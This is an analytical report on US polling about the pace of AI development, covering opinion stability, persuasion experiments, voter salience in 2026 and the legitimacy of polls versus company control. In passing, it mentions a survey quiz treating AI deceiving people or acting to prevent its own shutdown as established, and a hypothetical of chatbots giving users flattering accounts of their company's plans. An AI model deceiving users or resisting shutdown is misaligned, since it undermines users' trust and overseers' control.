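| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Local data centres | Ban / allow without AI rules | 57% / 21% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Local data centres | Ban / allow with AI rules | 38% / 47% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Approaches to advanced AI, rated separately | Support for heavy regulation; for an immediate pause | 73%; 64% |
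| YouGov, April 2023 | Six-month pause | Support with no argument; with one side; with both | 58%; 61%; 60% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause, with both sides mentioned | Support / oppose / neutral | 51% / 25% / 20% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2023 | Publicly run AI hub | Support as a public service; as a competitor | 76%; 73% |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Who should make AI policy | One national policy / 50 state policies | 71% / 29% |
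| YouGov, November 2025 | Blocking state AI laws | Support / oppose / not sure | 34% / 36% / 30% |
| Institute for Family Studies, 2025 | Blocking state AI rules through a military bill | Support / oppose | 19% / 57% |

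## Whether the answers are settled opinions

People who have never thought about the pace of AI can still answer a poll about it. The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone makes up on the spot, without having had an opinion before the question. He found the pattern in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed sides between interviews. But their 1960 answers matched their 1956 answers about as well as they matched their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1960 answers would have matched the 1956 ones less closely. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and the rest answered more or less at random.

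In the simplest version of his model, a share $s$ of people have a firm view and everyone else tosses a coin at each interview. The share who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question twice is then

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}.$$

If 80% of people repeat their answer, the share with firm views, $s$, is 60%. Suppose 64% of the sample say they want slower AI. The 40% who answer at random supply 20 of those 64 points. The other 44 come from people with firm views, about 73% of whom want slower AI. Random answers therefore make a real majority look smaller, and they cannot create a large one. People without a view inflate a majority only if they tend to pick the same side, for example because one option sounds more careful.

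John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later argued that most people have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind first. On this account, a woman who fears for her job and hopes for a cancer cure isn't guessing when a pollster calls, but her answer may change from one week to the next.

An opinion can be settled in some ways and not in others:

| An opinion is... | Evidence that would show it |
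|---|---|
| Informed | People who hold it answer factual questions about AI correctly |
| Stable | The same people give the same answer months apart |
| Resistant | People keep it after reading a good argument against it |
| Important | People vote, give money or change their behaviour because of it |

A man who has distrusted computers all his life may have a stable opinion of AI even though he knows little about it. An engineer who knows a great deal about AI may still decide how to vote based on taxes rather than AI.

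There is little direct evidence on whether people's answers are stable. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast hardly changed during 2026, but a total can stay the same while individuals change their answers in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions about AI in February–March and again in June–July 2026, and published totals for each round. To measure stability as Converse did, researchers would have to match each person's answers across rounds. Some totals have changed, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the year to September.

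### What people know about AI

In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They offered three answers and a chance to win a small payment for choosing the right one. Only 24% chose the correct answer, prediction techniques, over fixed rules or a copy of how the human brain works. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so many respondents had a mistaken idea of how AI works rather than no idea.

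Some people's understanding of AI changes easily. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people read a one-sentence definition of AI as a way to find patterns in data. Of them, 21% said it changed their understanding.

A person can have a reasonable view of how fast AI should develop without knowing how a language model works, just as she can want drug trials without knowing chemistry. It matters more whether she knows what AI can do. The Future of Life Institute quizzed people on this in 2025. The share who called concentrated power a good reason not to build superhuman AI was 48% among low scorers (up to 7 right answers out of 16), 65% in the middle group and 75% among high scorers (12 or more). With about 300 low scorers and 480 high scorers, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points between them, and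 the actual gap was 27 points.

But this does not show that learning about AI made people worry. According to Bryson Gillette, 53% of high scorers had a college degree, compared with 22% of low scorers. High scorers were also older and richer. Any of these differences could affect both what people know and how they feel about powerful companies.

The quiz may also have measured worry about AI. For some questions, the correct answer was that AI could already deceive people or act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would get these right without knowing anything about it.

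Low scorers were also less likely to agree with statements of any kind. Only 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. Some of them may have been unsure or not reading carefully. But this can explain only part of the pattern, because the gap was larger for risks than for benefits. Averaged over six possible benefits and six risks of superhuman AI, high scorers were 8 percentage points more likely than low scorers to see a benefit as a good reason to build it, and 25 points more likely to see a risk as a good reason not to.

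People who *said* they knew a lot about AI resembled the low scorers, the finding that least fits the idea that knowledge causes worry. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Either many people overrate their knowledge, or they have learned something reassuring from working with AI that the quiz did not cover. Dreksler and colleagues found similarly mixed results in their review. People who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it in general but more worried about particular risks.

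### What happens when people hear an argument

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether arguments change opinions, in a randomised experiment with 11,418 adults in October and November 2024, about a third of them in each country. A control group read nothing, while the others read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician.

The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. People had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group.

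| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement would lower that to about 61% and the pessimistic one would raise it to about 71%, so most people wanted intervention whichever politician's statement they read. The overall preference was fairly resistant to the statements, although individual reasons changed more.

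The statements mostly moved people away from their earlier beliefs. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the other two led mainly those who had started out optimistic to mention job losses. This is the opposite of what usually happens when politicians argue about a divisive subject, and Battiston and colleagues think it helps explain why parties have avoided AI. A politician who raises the subject may leave voters more moderate and less inclined to act.

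Two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining difference between the groups. That suggests one speech has little lasting effect on opinions about AI policy. However, with roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points.

Environmental arguments have had similarly modest effects on policy views. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had each of 2,142 Americans read that AI saves energy, read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, or read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

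Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies moved only about a fifth as far, so people can evidently change their minds about a fact without changing their minds much about policy. Support averaged 41.7 in the control group, and the negative message raised it by 5.4 points. The positive message lowered it by 4.2, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so this is at best suggestive evidence that good news weakens support for regulation. Even after that fall, the average would be about 37, well on the side of more rules.

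An older experiment comes closer to the question of pace, because it asked about banning AI. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, told some of 1,936 American adults that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others that it "could spell the end of humanity". They averaged answers on developing, funding and banning AI into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive). People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. A random person from the first group would be more supportive than a random person from the second about 55% of the time. Neither group differed clearly from people who had read no argument, who averaged 2.50. Most of the participants had never used a chatbot like today's, so the result is better evidence of how little a single sentence changes opinions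 than of what people think now.

All these experiments used a single message from a stranger or an invented politician. In a real campaign, voters hear a message repeated for months by leaders they already trust. A Republican who ignores a paragraph about productivity might still follow Trump. The experiments show that most people keep their policy preferences after a brief argument, which is a weaker test than the campaign they would hear if Congress were about to vote on a slowdown.

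### What people say after discussion, or without a list of answers

A deliberative poll is a more demanding test. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after, so the organisers can see who changed their minds.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum of this kind on how chatbots should behave towards their users, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In Belgium in 2024, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends to write recommendations on AI for the European Union. Agreed recommendations show what a group can accept together, but not how many members changed their minds. Neither forum was designed to measure views on the pace of frontier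 research, so it remains unclear whether deliberation would increase or reduce support for a slowdown.

A cheaper method is to brief people individually. Voice of the People, an American non-profit organisation, usually shows respondents arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, in which large majorities of both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. That is evidence that opinions on control withstand counterarguments, though people who read alone don't have to defend their views to someone who disagrees.

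Open-ended surveys test something else, whether people think of a subject at all before a pollster mentions it. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 Americans what they would want to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Its analysis sorted the conversations into 13 themes, including these:

| Theme | Share of people who raised it |
|---|---|
| Everyday use | 63% |
| Companies' responsibility and trustworthiness | 32% |
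| Work and the economy | 29% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 21% |
| Long-term risks to humanity | 20% |
| Governance, regulation and power | 19% |
| Environment and local communities | 12% |

The speed of AI development was not among the 13 themes. Some people probably mentioned it while talking about jobs or regulation, but not often or separately enough for it to form a theme. So it may be that many people agree AI development is "too fast" when they hear the claim, but few would bring it up themselves. The people in this survey had agreed to chat with an AI and were not representative of the country. Those who dislike AI most presumably declined.

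A fifth of the sample raised long-term risks, and they mentioned the subject nearly six times each in conversations of at most 12 questions. People without a real opinion on a subject rarely mention it that often. The average answer to a closed question may therefore combine a minority with developed views and a larger group who broadly sympathise with them.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April. The largest group, 33%, were concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. Most respondents had little to say about particular companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart, so it seems unlikely that many have a firm view on which companies should control AI.

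The same people gave different answers about military AI depending on the example. After hearing that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, most of those who spoke about AI in war opposed it. After hearing that AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more people approved than disapproved. Slingshot Strategies says the answers shifted because the first question was abstract and the second was specific. But the first question described a company's moral objection and the second described a military success, so people may have followed the cue in each, as Zaller and Feldman's theory predicts.

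### Whether AI decides votes

In March 2026, Schneier urged candidates of either party to campaign against AI's harms (*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*). But AI came last among voters' reasons for their vote in November, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled voters after the election (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

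Earlier polls had similar results. In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts named AI as the top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26*, 2026). In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). On election day, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

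Questions that allow only one answer understate how much people care about everything else. Housing also got 1% in Navigator Research's poll, which probably doesn't mean that voters don't care about rent. The conflict with Iran got 2%, yet by late October it was among voters' three leading priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Concern about the war may have grown over the summer, but Gallup also asked a different question. Some voters who named the economy may have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs or electricity bills.

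Questions that let people call every issue important are a poor measure of how much they care about any one of them. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of American voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but respondents could say this without choosing AI over other issues.

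Voters also had trouble expressing a view on AI through their choice of party. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who cared deeply about slowing AI might have had no candidate to vote for, and her vote would then look the same as a vote from someone who didn't care.

Some voters have decided on data centres directly. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Polls did predict votes in this case, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) had cited a poll just before the election in which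 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community.

These contests are weak evidence of opinion on the pace of research. They took place where someone cared enough to put a measure on the ballot, and many voters were thinking of water and electricity bills. But some may have wanted to make a broader complaint. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek webinar after the election that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

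The ballot results also show why a low-salience preference can still matter. In a race for Congress, voters weigh their views on AI against their views on prices, health care and war. On a ballot measure, they vote on a single issue, so people who rarely think about data centres decide the outcome along with those who care most about them. Cygnal's own poll is consistent with this. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

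Members of Congress have less reason to act on such a preference if they don't expect to lose votes by ignoring it. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill April Edition* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' three most important issues.

### Petitions, donations and people's own use of AI

Stated willingness to act is a poor guide to action. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, about 43% of people said they would sign one of three petitions about AI, but about 3% of the sample did. The design caused part of the drop, because the survey company allowed the link to the petition site only at the end, when people wanted to leave. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Donations would be a stronger test because they cost money, but donations to political groups come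 disproportionately from rich people and from companies with a stake in the result.

A common argument against taking the polls seriously is that people's behaviour contradicts them. Harbath reports that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. According to this argument, they would stop if they really thought AI was a danger.

A person can use a product and still want the government to regulate it, as most drivers do with cars. One person who gives up ChatGPT makes no difference to how fast OpenAI trains its next model, but may fall behind colleagues who keep using it. Harbath's two figures imply that at least 34% of voters both use AI weekly and consider a candidate's plan for regulation and job protection important (53 + 81 − 100). In Bryson Gillette's survey, about 70% of the people who thought expert-level AI should never be built, or should wait until it was controllable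 and safe, had used AI tools.

How often people use AI is still related to their opinion of it. In the same survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares in any group, although even among them regulation was more popular. Perhaps using AI makes people like it, or people who like it use it more. Many users would probably resist a policy that took away the tools they have now. A slowdown in frontier research would not take those tools away, so their use of today's chatbots is little evidence of whether they want companies to build much more powerful systems.

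## What survey majorities can justify in governing AI's speed

Even if better polls showed beyond doubt that most Americans want slower AI development, Congress would still have to decide whether this preference justifies restraining companies that have broken no law. The answer depends on who has the right to set the pace of AI development and where that right comes from.

### Two meanings of legitimacy

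Political theorists use "legitimacy" in two senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. A decision-maker is legitimate in the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, if people believe it has the right to make binding decisions, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. A dictator whose subjects adore him may be legitimate only in the sociological sense, while a fairly elected president who most people wrongly think cheated is legitimate only in the normative sense.

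In Anthropic's survey, few Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, which suggests that few think the companies have a right to set its pace. But surveys only measure beliefs, so showing that the companies have no such right takes a moral argument. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when its holder can justify it in terms of people's own beliefs. If most Americans think people should have a say in decisions that could kill them, a company that makes such decisions without giving them a say is using its power illegitimately by their standards.

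A right to decide can rest on several grounds. Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from responding to what people want, from output legitimacy, which comes from institutions that reliably solve common problems and prevent abuse. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy for the process in between, which depends on whether officials answer for their decisions, publish information and consult the groups affected. A poll could contribute to input legitimacy. A company that publishes its safety tests and invites comments improves throughput legitimacy, but Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that throughput legitimacy cannot replace the other two.

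Scharpf also argues that a policy needs stronger justification the more it harms the people who have to obey it. A limit on frontier research could cost companies billions of dollars, so it needs a stronger justification than a rule about labelling chatbots.

There is some evidence that fair procedures make people accept decisions they dislike. In an experiment published in 1994 and described in Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity*, interviewers told 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area about a congressional committee's imaginary decision on aid to hospitals that perform abortions. They varied what the committee decided, whether it represented all points of view and whether people had a voice in its proceedings. Based on this experiment, a second one and a survey, Tyler concluded that people's view of Congress's legitimacy depends on whether they think its procedures are fair, independently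 of whether they agree with its decisions. Some studies of the Supreme Court found no such effect.

Tyler writes in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that people judge procedures by whether they are heard, whether the decision-maker is neutral, and whether it seems trustworthy and respectful. A private agreement among five AI companies would do badly on the first two, even if it produced the pace most people wanted.

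### From a poll to a policy

Campaigners who cite polls in favour of a slowdown rely on an argument like this, though they rarely state all of it:

1. A majority wants AI developed more slowly or more safely.
2. People have considered the matter enough for their preference to count.
3. The preference is specific enough to select a policy.
4. The people asked include the people affected.
5. Decision-makers ought to follow such preferences.

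Polls give much stronger evidence that a majority wants AI developed more safely than that a majority wants it developed more slowly. Gallup's respondents accepted slower AI development in exchange for safety rules by a wide margin, but Politico's were split when slowing down could mean falling behind. A government could cite these polls to justify safety rules that also delay AI, but they give less support for delaying AI to gain time regardless of what China does.

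Whether people have considered the matter enough depends on the standard. One of the political scientist Robert Dahl's five criteria for a democratic process is enlightened understanding. It requires that every member have an equal and effective opportunity to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences, but not that they pass a test (*On Democracy*, 1998). Most people don't know how chatbots work, but many voters also know little about central banking, and their votes still count.

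However, an election follows months of public argument, and most people answering a poll about a slowdown have heard nothing comparable. The remedy is to hold a public debate about a slowdown. That debate would need facts that the companies have and the public lacks, such as how much AI now speeds up their own research, so a company that keeps those facts secret has little standing to dismiss the public as ignorant.

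The polls are least useful for selecting a policy. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, a ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation but lost to mandatory standards. Dahl rejects an association whose members all have equal votes but where a committee of the richest property owners decides what they may vote on, because whoever controls the agenda can control the result. A pollster has similar power over a survey. Still, "no regulation" lost to both alternatives by more than three to one. Polls like this are more useful for identifying policies the public rejects than for choosing among the rest.

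### Who should be asked

Most of these polls cover American adults, about 3% of the world's population, but an accident with an American AI system could harm people anywhere. National governments often make decisions that affect foreigners. Dahl admits that democracies have sometimes treated outsiders cruelly, though no worse than other governments have. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a supporter of a ban on superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. On that view, Americans may be entitled to slow their own companies, but a majority in favor of speed would not justify letting those companies endanger everyone else.

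A worldwide survey could not authorise a decision on its own. Scharpf points out that majority rule is legitimate only within a political community, and not every group of people is one. Germans accept being outvoted by other Germans but have never agreed to let Indian or Chinese majorities decide for them. Negotiators could still use a worldwide survey to learn what people in each country would accept.

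Nobody can poll future people, and both those who want to slow AI and those who want to speed it up can claim to speak for them. If AI caused human extinction, they would never exist, while a long delay might deny them cures or wealth. One way to respect them without guessing what they want is to avoid decisions they could not reverse. In Dahl's account of democracy, the members can always change a policy. A legislature can end a pause the following year, but if a company builds a system that nobody can control, every later majority loses the power to decide.

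The risk of irreversible harm is an argument for caution that does not depend on polls. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, since people who die of a disease during a pause do not benefit from a later cure. Officials who gain power to enforce a pause may also be reluctant to give up that power.

### Whether decision-makers should follow the majority

A common objection is that experts should decide. Plato wanted wise guardians to rule, an idea Dahl considers the main historical rival to democracy. Dahl replies that relying on experts for advice differs from giving them the final say: a doctor may know which treatment works best, but the patient decides whether to have it. Many political decisions also require weighing one good against another. Engineers may be able to estimate how much a six-month delay would reduce the risk of a disaster, but they have no special knowledge of how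 much reduction would justify making patients wait six months for a new medicine.

Dahl's reply is weaker on factual questions, since a majority can be wrong about whether a slowdown would reduce the risk. But these questions can be separated from the choice of how much risk to accept. Elected representatives could, for example, set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and experts could judge whether a particular system meets it. At present, experts might not be able to estimate such a small risk, and the AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 disagreed about how fast AI should advance.

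Majorities can also override minorities who care much more. Suppose 60 people would each pay $10 for slower AI, and 40 people with a serious illness would each pay $50 for faster AI. A majority vote would slow AI, which is worth $600 to the first group but costs the second $2,000. Money is a poor measure here, because poor people can offer less of it for the same benefit. But a slowdown also has intense supporters, including people who expect AI to kill their children, and a poll that only counts the people on each side can't be used to compare how strongly the two groups care.

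Dahl notes that almost every law harms somebody, so the fair test of a democratic process is whether it harms people's basic interests less in the long run than the alternatives. Legislators can also reduce the harm a law does, for instance by exempting specialised medical systems from a limit on general-purpose AI.

Others say that people can already express their preferences by voting. Elections give every adult an equal vote, while a poll asks 1,000 people questions that someone else chose. This is a good reason not to treat a poll as an order. But very few Americans voted on the basis of AI in November 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what they want done. Scharpf himself calls elections "an extremely crude mechanism" for expressing preferences. He thinks they still make governments responsive, because politicians cannot predict which issue will turn voters against them, so they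 have to pay attention to many. Polls help politicians do that, so polling can support representative government without competing with it.

It is therefore more defensible to say that a large and lasting majority gives officials a reason to act than to say that they must follow it. On this view, officials who decide otherwise owe the public an explanation. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a state must justify how it provides security and order as well as provide them. If officials think a slowdown would hand control to China, they can publish their evidence and let others challenge it.

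### The companies' claim to set the pace

When no law sets the pace of AI, a few companies do. They too need a justification for that power, and *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) outlines the usual one, which is that businesses earn legitimacy through competition, contracts and accountability to shareholders.

Purchases, contracts and shareholder votes justify a good deal of what companies do, but not the pace of frontier research. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT is buying today's product and has not agreed to whatever OpenAI builds next. People who never signed a contract could still be harmed. Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, which is one of Dahl's examples of political inequality.

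A better defence of the companies is that people in a free country don't need a vote before they do research, and anyone who wants to stop them has to give a reason. Congress could restrict frontier AI at any time and has not. This argument is strong for most research but weaker when the work endangers people who have not consented. A chemist can study explosives in theory without approval but needs a permit to store ten tonnes of them beside a school. Amodei and many employees of AI companies say their own work may carry risks on that scale.

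Companies could instead claim that, as experts, they know best. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified if people would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A well-informed company might pass that test if it chose the pace it thought best for everyone. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that competition keeps companies from slowing down alone. If they are right, competition sets the pace, which may be faster than any of the companies' leaders thinks wise.

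Being open about decisions does not answer the objection. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) discusses Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a published set of principles for how they should behave. He accepts that it is a serious effort but argues that transparency is different from democratic authorisation, and proposes that the public help draft such documents. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that court-like procedures may make a platform's moderation fairer without justifying how much power its chief executive has. Both papers concern rules for content or behaviour, but the same point applies to speed. Anthropic could fully explain its research schedule without having anyone's permission to impose the risk.

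*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares AI with nuclear power, which the US government promoted in its "Atoms for Peace" programme. Voters could hold that government to account. AI companies, by contrast, present the enormous importance of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) as a reason for private firms to govern it, although a technology's importance is usually a reason for more public control.

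The table applies Dahl's criteria to a national poll and to the companies' decisions.

| Dahl's criterion | A national poll on AI's pace | Companies setting the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Effective participation | Only the sample can answer, and its members cannot try to persuade each other | Staff, investors and invited advisers can argue their case |
| Equal votes | Roughly equal after weighting, but the result binds nobody | Votes depend on shares and seniority |
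| Enlightened understanding | Most people know little about frontier research | Executives know a great deal, and the public knows what they publish |
| Control of the agenda | The pollster and sponsor choose the options | Executives choose the options |
| Inclusion of adults | A good sample represents one country's adults | Almost everyone is excluded |

A poll falls well short of a democratic decision, but it includes far more of the people affected than a company board meeting does. Anyone who rejects polls on that ground should also reject the companies' authority over the pace of AI development, unless they have a separate argument for it.

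### Whether American and Chinese policy is out of line with public opinion

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude from their seven-country experiment that AI policy is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand", especially in the United States and China. They say American policy favours innovation, leaves much to companies and relies on national action, while Chinese policy combines rapid innovation with state control. Their conclusion goes further than saying that governments should consider public preferences.

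Their data support the claim about the United States in one respect. The table shows how often people in each country would be expected to choose a proposal over a random rival. These predictions come from applying the additive model described earlier to rounded figures.

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules, government, national | 60% | 58% |
| Safety rules, technology firms, national | 57% | 48% |
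| Innovation rules, government, national | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation rules, technology firms, national | 40% | 47% |

Of these four proposals, the one that resembles American policy is the least popular among Americans. It trails mostly because its goal is innovation. Changing the goal to safety adds 17 points, while switching from companies to government adds no more than 3. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so these results are no reason to call a national approach misaligned with public preferences.

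The claim about China is much weaker. Chinese respondents preferred national rules written by government, which is what they have. Their slight preference for safety over innovation could be due to chance ($p = 0.072$), and the proposal closest to Chinese policy does only about one point worse than the most popular one. Lundgren and Tallberg say that China's approach diverges from public preferences on whether rules should be national, but that is true only of the average across seven countries.

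The finding of misalignment between policy and public preferences also depends on how each country's policy is classified. Lundgren and Tallberg cite a 2025 executive order as evidence of the American approach, but during 2026 the Trump administration restricted one of Anthropic's models and signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. They did not plan the comparison with real policies when they registered the study. They also did not ask respondents about the pace of research, so even a sound finding of misalignment would not show that either country's AI is advancing faster than its people want.

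Nor would a government become legitimate in the normative sense just because its policy matched public opinion. Chinese citizens may like their government's AI rules, but they cannot vote the government out if they change their minds.

### Public consent to superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. The Future of Life Institute published the statement on October 22, 2025, with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

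The Statement's two conditions protect against different mistakes. Experts deciding alone might accept a risk that most people would refuse, while public approval without scientific consensus might allow a dangerous system that companies had advertised well. But the Statement does not define "strong public buy-in", and each plausible definition gives power to different people.

The threshold matters most when opinion is divided. If lifting the ban required 60% support, the ban would stay even if 55% of the public wanted superintelligence. Supporters can defend that because building superintelligence may be irreversible. But a similar threshold for imposing the ban might keep it from being adopted. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was safe and controllable, which is less than two-thirds.

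Sampling error creates another problem. Suppose the law lifts the ban as soon as one poll of 1,000 people finds 60% support, and true support is steady at 58%. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so each poll has about a 10% chance of reaching 60% by luck. With a new poll every month, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

$$1-0.9^{12}\approx 72\%.$$

Requiring three successful polls in a row would reduce the chance to about 0.1% for any given set of three polls. If true support were 64%, all three would almost always succeed.

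The question should describe an actual decision. People asked "Do you support superintelligence?" might imagine anything from a cure for cancer to a robot army. A better question would specify the system, its developer, who would control it, the risks independent scientists had found, and what would happen if the ban stayed. Supporters and opponents could agree on the wording before anyone knew which side it would help.

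Even the institute's own summary depends heavily on interpretation. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which might well produce a race.

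It is also unclear whose approval would count. If only Americans' approval counted, people elsewhere would have no say in a system that might endanger them. If every country's public had a veto, a single government could block superintelligence forever by influencing its own citizens. A worldwide majority would give great weight to India and China, which together have over a third of the world's people and whose respondents showed the weakest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

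Everyone with a stake in the survey result would have reason to influence it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who remembers hearing people there say, "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would not let them build it. Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, but it becomes manipulation when, for example, a company hides unfavourable test results or has its chatbots give users a flattering account of its plans. Campaigners could exaggerate dangers, and a government that wanted superintelligence for its armed forces could choose the survey's date and wording. An independent statistical agency could reduce these risks by fixing the question years in advance and publishing all the data, but its independence would need protection.

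Mowshowitz also recounts an objection to the ban itself from the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued that enforcing it would take a global organisation with nearly unchecked power. One supporter of the ban replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power in that way. Tegmark added that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Public support for a ban therefore does little to settle whether to adopt one until people know who would enforce it, though Ball's point does not show that a ban would be wrong.

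### Ways to turn a preference into a decision

A government that wanted to act on public opinion could do so in several ways, which differ in who ends up controlling the pace.

| Procedure | Who would control the pace | How others could check or withdraw that power |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected legislators and, in the United States, the president | Courts can review the law, and a later legislature can repeal it |
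| Referendum | Voters, within the options on the ballot | Voters can reverse the decision in another referendum |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever acts on its advice | Legislators can ignore the advice, and members leave when their work ends |
| Independent regulator | Appointed officials | Courts can review decisions, and legislators can change its powers |
| International agreement | The governments that sign it, and their inspectors | A government can refuse to ratify it or withdraw |

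Legislation has the strongest ordinary claim to authority, because voters can remove the people who pass it. But a president who opposes a slowdown can veto the bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A law with fixed speed limits could also be out of date within months, so legislators would probably delegate the details.

A referendum lets people vote on AI separately from taxes or abortion. In September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear power stations and, on the same day, rejected a proposal to abandon nuclear power. Those two votes distinguished a pause from an end more clearly than most AI polls do. But whoever writes the question has much power over the result, and rich companies can spend heavily on the campaign. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans could vote this way only in states and towns.

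A citizens' assembly would give a small group, chosen by lot, time to question experts before recommending a pace. Its members would understand the issue better than poll respondents do, but people who were not chosen would have no vote, and the organisers would choose the experts. A referendum on the assembly's recommendation would give everyone the final say. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban the following year. Forums on AI have so far dealt with questions other than the pace of research.

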